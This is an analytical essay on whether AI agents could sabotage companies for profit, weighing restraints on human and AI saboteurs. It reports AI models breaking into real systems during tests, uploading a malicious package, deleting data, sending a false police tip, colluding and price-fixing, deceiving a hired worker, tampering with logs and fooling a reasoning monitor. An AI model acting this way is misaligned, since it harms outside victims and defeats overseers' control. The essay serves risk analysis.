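In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four intrusions by its Claude models into real organisations' computers. All four happened during tests of hacking skill, in which the models had to retrieve secret data from a fictional target. The models had been told they had no internet access, but according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment online. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. Another downloaded a company's user data in bulk and deleted records.

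The intrusions happened during seven test runs, each with 10 to 34 hours of active work. Nobody was watching, though anyone who had been would have had plenty of time to step in. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed the first three intrusions on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI announced that its own models had broken out of a test.

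Anthropic had used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts, but the search missed some. In August, staff collecting transcripts for METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models, came across the missing ones and found a fourth intrusion, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, which would have taken one person about 380 working years at five minutes each. The wider search found the same four intrusions and no others as serious.

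An AI reviewer makes a search on this scale possible, but it can be fooled. Anthropic tested its monitoring tools on the intrusions it had studied closely. The new tools, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught them. A monitor that read the models' reasoning afterwards missed the software library case, because the model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor treated that as true. These tests probably overstate how well the tools work, since Anthropic already knew what they had to find.

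Agents can also tamper with the evidence. Anthropic's alignment researchers describe simulations in which agents altered records and hid a change to some code. A log is therefore much better evidence if the agent can't edit it.

Victims may have even less evidence than the operator. On 18 July 2026 the model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model's task was to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. The model wrote that it might have information about the case and left the name and contact fields blank, according to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026).

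The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reports that the police learned of it when Anthropic contacted them on 7 October. That was 81 days after the model sent the tip. Anthropic found this case and similar ones in a review that began in July, according to Сизов's *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (2026), on the Ukrainian site InternetUA.

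An 81-day delay would matter a great deal if the sabotage were for profit. Polymarket's bets on the temperature in Paris concern a single day, so a winner would have had more than eleven weeks to move the money. Anthropic had nothing to gain from the tip, whereas an operator whose agent had just made a suspiciously good trade would be less eager to read the log, and might not keep one.

### Recklessness without profit

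None of these agents stood to make money. Anthropic found that in all four intrusions the model was only trying to finish its exercise, and had not tried to hide its actions or work with other agents. Like the attack on Hugging Face, the incidents show that an agent may harm strangers as a means to an ordinary goal, but they don't show an agent choosing a victim to win a bet.

Claude Mythos 5, the model that uploaded the malicious package, behaved worst. Researchers edited the evidence it had seen and restarted it from various points in the transcript. When they made it clearer that its environment was real, the model acknowledged more often that it might do harm, but its behaviour hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown the same computer output without the preceding context, were much more likely to conclude that it came from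 a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let it continue.

The other models responded better to some kinds of evidence. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. An internal research model stopped as soon as it realised that its surroundings were real, but that may have been luck, because it kept attacking in most reruns.

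Biased reasoning of this kind can remove several restraints at once. Both pL and S in the inequality depend on the agent believing that its victims and the consequences are real. If it persuades itself that they aren't, it will act as if both terms were zero. An embezzler who tells himself that he is only borrowing makes a similar mistake, but he still believes that the company is real.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) saw similar behaviour when it gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately switched on. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That 21 percent rate would be a poor estimate for a trading agent, because AISI had told the model to hack and had turned off the safeguards that Anthropic puts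 on its general-release models.

The false police tip is one of a group of incidents that are milder but more informative about everyday work. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes agents that submitted sensitive forms on real websites, ran commands on servers by exploiting a basic software flaw, or accessed data behind a paywall. The company says the cases it has found so far had minimal effects. It attributes most of them to "persistence", meaning that the agent works around an obstacle when it should stop.

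An agent's persistence could easily become manipulation if it held a bet whose outcome it could influence. Some event contracts settle on a report or reading that a false submission might change, and an agent that sends the police a false tip for practice might send one to a settlement source for money. No published case shows an agent manipulating a contract this way.

### Accounts, funds and names

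To profit from sabotage, an agent also needs somewhere to trade and money to trade with. American stockbrokers have to collect each customer's name, date of birth, address and identification number, and verify the customer's identity. Kalshi, as a regulated exchange, checks its customers too. An agent that trades through such an account leaves the same trail as the account's owner would. If the agent's log also survives, investigators can see when the agent first considered the trade and what else it did that day, which is far more than they could learn from Duronio's broker.

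An agent acting for itself has no identity documents, so it can't open an account in its own name. It would have to misuse its operator's account or get a person to open one, and either would leave a record or a witness.

Identity checks are much weaker in parts of the cryptocurrency market. Whoever holds a crypto wallet's secret key controls it, and software can generate a key in a moment without giving anyone's name. For years Polymarket's overseas exchange let people trade from a wallet without proving who they were. The trades appear on a public ledger, so firms such as Chainalysis can trace the money, but the ledger lists only addresses, not names. Investigators often get a name when the owner changes the winnings into dollars at an exchange that checks its customers. A person eventually has to do that to pay for things like rent. An agent that wants only computing time may be able to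 pay for it in cryptocurrency, so investigators are less likely to identify it this way.

Mythos 5 ran into a small version of these obstacles. It needed an email address to upload its package, and it needed a phone number, which cost money, to register the address. Anthropic reports that the model tried to use credentials for online payment services and looked for cryptocurrency, without success. It then found a free email provider, so the payment barrier only delayed it. Strict checks at one exchange will likewise achieve little if an exchange with looser checks lists the same contract.

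A skilled agent may also find it easier to get money by stealing than by betting. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes a test built from 405 smart contracts, programs that hold and move cryptocurrency, which attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. In a simulation, Mythos Preview, an earlier model in the same family, exploited every flaw Anthropic tested. Live contracts should be harder, because attackers had already found the weaknesses in these ones. Still, theft brings in money at once and doesn't depend on market depth or how investors react, so agents that can steal this well may have little use for sabotage.

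One proposal is to give agents identifiers that work like number plates. A website or exchange could look up who is responsible for an agent and notice when 50 accounts belong to one operator. The technical standards planned in Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act would be a step toward such identifiers. Identifiers would help most with careless operators, such as a fund that never expected its agent to attack anyone. They would do little about an operator who leaves them off, unless exchanges refused orders from agents without one. That would be hard to enforce, because an agent's order looks the same as one from a person or an ordinary program.

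### Copies as accomplices

Human accomplices are a danger to a saboteur because any of them might talk. Copies of one model should tend to make the same decisions because they have the same training, so they should keep a secret better than accomplices who decide independently. For the same reason, if one copy refuses a job, the others probably will too.

The evidence suggests that copies of a model behave similarly but far from identically. In AISI's test, the same model went out of bounds in nine of 43 runs. If each run independently has a 21 percent chance of doing so, an operator who starts ten runs has about a 90 percent chance of getting at least one that does, but a plan that needs five copies to misbehave together would work only about once in 2,500 attempts. Running many copies is therefore most useful for a crime that one copy can commit alone.

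Repeating a refused request is also easier with agents. Each person who turned down Mark Barnett's $10,000 would have remembered the offer, but a new copy of a model has no memory of what an earlier copy refused, so an operator can reword the request and try again.

He can't do this in private if he rents the model from its developer, because the developer can examine what its customers ask for. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including scams and fraud. The company shared intelligence with the authorities where appropriate. An operator who runs a downloaded model on his own computers avoids this scrutiny.

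The agent might also inform on the saboteur. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) describes a simulated workplace in which an agent called Atlas found evidence of wrongdoing. After trying and failing to alert outside researchers, it gave the evidence to a junior employee, urged her to raise the matter outside the company and helped her leak it. Maury Shenk, who runs an AI alignment company, warned against relying on the simulation to predict behaviour in a real workplace. Even so, a saboteur could not be sure that such an agent would not expose him. But an agent that can persuade an employee to leak documents might also be able to persuade one to do something more harmful.

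### Collusion between agents

Agents may also cooperate without anyone recruiting them. According to Сизов, OpenAI's agents worked together to break into websites, including some belonging to the Australian government, while looking for information. Anthropic mentions a business test in which Claude Fable 5 took part in price-fixing and justified it to itself, although it had earlier called the practice unethical. The price-fixing is closer to sabotage for profit than the break-ins are, because the agent was trying to make more money by breaking a rule it knew. In both cases, the agents cooperated without the threats or long acquaintance that human conspirators often need.

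Auditors need a way to tell collusion from poor teamwork. *Colosseum* (2026) studies teams of agents that share a goal and talk through message boards, though some agents may secretly pursue a different goal. Each agent picks an action, and a formula gives the team's score for any combination of actions, so an auditor can calculate what the score would have been if a suspected group had acted differently. If five agents score 80 but would have scored 100 had two of them chosen other actions, those two lowered the team's score by 20 points. The auditor then reads their messages to see whether they planned it.

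This method requires a known formula for the team's score, which real markets don't have. If two trading agents buy puts on a company just before a third agent attacks it, nobody can calculate what honest agents would have bought, so investigators would have to rely on messages, timing and shared ownership, much as they do with people.

### Hiring people

An agent that needs something done in the physical world can pay a person to do it. In a test that OpenAI described in 2023, GPT-4 asked a worker on the errand site TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots. The worker asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker gave it the answer. Researchers had helped with some of the steps. In 2026 a site called RentAHuman began offering people's services directly to AI agents.

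These services weaken the restraint that stopped Barnett, whose recruit knew what the job was. Someone doing an errand for a stranger online may not know what it is for, so he has no moral reason to refuse. He can still describe the job to the police afterwards, and the payment leaves a record. For openly violent work, an agent would have the same trouble Barnett had finding someone willing who was not an informant.

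### The falling price of skill

Few people can break into a company's computers, so most would-be saboteurs would have to learn how or hire someone. AI lowers this part of C. How much it lowers it depends on whether the saboteur lacks the skill to find a weakness in software or the skill to build an exploit, a program that takes advantage of the weakness.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index. The index mostly measures how well models build exploits. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to selected organisations in April 2026, was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

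The improvement in finding software weaknesses is less certain. The number of serious flaws recorded at 21 notable organisations was 142 percent above its 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models for this work, so the organisations may have found more flaws simply because they searched harder. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, heavily checked software that other AI tools had already scanned.

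An attack on a company usually takes many steps in a row, so results on whole attacks matter more to a saboteur than results on single steps. In one simulated test of whole attacks, Epoch AI reports success rates of 16.6 percent for Claude Opus 4.8, 29.2 percent for Mythos Preview and 36.7 percent for Mythos 5. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also found a significant improvement in multi-step attacks.

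If AI agents make hacking cheaper, smaller bets become worthwhile. Suppose a team of human hackers would charge $150,000 to attack a listed company, and its shares then fall by 0.89 percent, the average drop Maréchal and colleagues found. Leaving aside the risks of failure and arrest, a saboteur would have to short about $17 million of shares to break even. If an agent could do the same work for $5,000, he would need to short only about $560,000. Many more people could short that much, though a one-day rise in the stock market could still wipe out the profit.

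Defenders can buy the same skill. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said the latest models had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks. If companies fix flaws faster than attackers exploit them, q falls along with C and the saboteur may be no better off. Epoch AI expects that if such abilities became widely available, companies would have to fix their software much faster to avoid a big increase in successful attacks.

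Ordinary customers can't make full use of these skills because the released products have safeguards. Anthropic found that the filters on Fable 5 would have blocked all three intrusions it studied in depth. The skills should therefore help saboteurs most when they have a capable model without safeguards. They help much less with arson or poisoning, which still require someone to be there in person.

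### Trained refusals and a developer's good name

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and a reliable refusal would have the same effect as a very large S. It would also have an advantage over one person's conscience, because improving a model improves every copy of it. When Anthropic recreated the conditions of the software library case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. This was true, so it is unclear how they would behave in a real environment.

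A rate of 30 percent is still far too high for anyone to rely on the refusals, and they seem weakest where they would matter most for a trading agent. Сизов reports that Anthropic considers its alignment training not yet good enough for skills such as searching the web and using a computer. An operator may also have a model without these refusals. Like people, agents may be more reluctant to cause more serious harm, but Mythos 5's behaviour suggests that this reluctance can fail if the agent decides that the victims are imaginary.

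S also includes the saboteur's standing with other people. An agent has no standing of its own to lose, but its developer does. If a model became known for attacking companies, customers could leave and regulators could step in, which would cost the developer far more than any single bet could earn. This gives developers a strong reason to prevent sabotage. Anthropic suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations after the October findings. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) sets out further changes. Concern for its reputation may have contributed to these measures, as may the lawsuits against OpenAI and the attention of the White House.

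Reputation can also give a developer a reason to keep quiet about an incident or describe it generously. In July Anthropic said the intrusions were closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour by its models. In September it withdrew that judgement and admitted it had relied too much on the models' stated beliefs. It has given METR wide access to the transcripts and to its employees for an independent investigation. Outside checks like this make reputation a better restraint, because the developer can't control what the public learns. But if an anonymous operator runs a downloaded model, the public may never find out which developer made it.

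### The restraints compared

An agent has an accountable operator if courts can reach a person or company that is responsible for it and keeps records of what it does. An agent has no accountable operator if its operator can't be found or if it has escaped its operator's control.

| Restraint | Human saboteur | AI agent with an accountable operator | AI agent with no accountable operator |
|---|---|---|---|
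| Small or uncertain gains (G and q) | Strong for most bets, weak where one person can cause the outcome | About the same, though an agent can search more contracts for an easy one | About the same, but theft may pay better |
| Chance of being caught (p) | Moderate, as the damage and the trade both leave evidence | Potentially very high, but only if someone reads the logs in time | Low for computer attacks, as the victim may not notice and nobody reads the logs |
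| Punishment (L) | Prison, fines and a lost career | Falls on the operator, mostly as damages if nobody ordered the act | Almost none |
| Access to money and accounts | Easy to get, but usually in the saboteur's own name | Easy to get, in the operator's name | Hard at regulated brokers, easier in crypto markets |
| Accomplices (part of C) | Strong, since recruits may refuse or talk | Mixed: copies are cheap, but the developer may be watching and the agent may inform | Weak for computer work, still strong for open violence |
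| Skill and cost (part of C) | Strong for hacking, weak for arson | Weaker for hacking, though safeguards block some of it | Weakest for hacking, if the model has no safeguards |
| Conscience (part of S) | Strong for most people, especially against violence | Trained refusals, which vary by model and can fail | Unreliable, and absent if someone has removed the refusals |
| Standing with others (part of S) | Strong for people with a good name to lose | Falls on the operator and developer | Almost none, unless someone traces the model to its developer |
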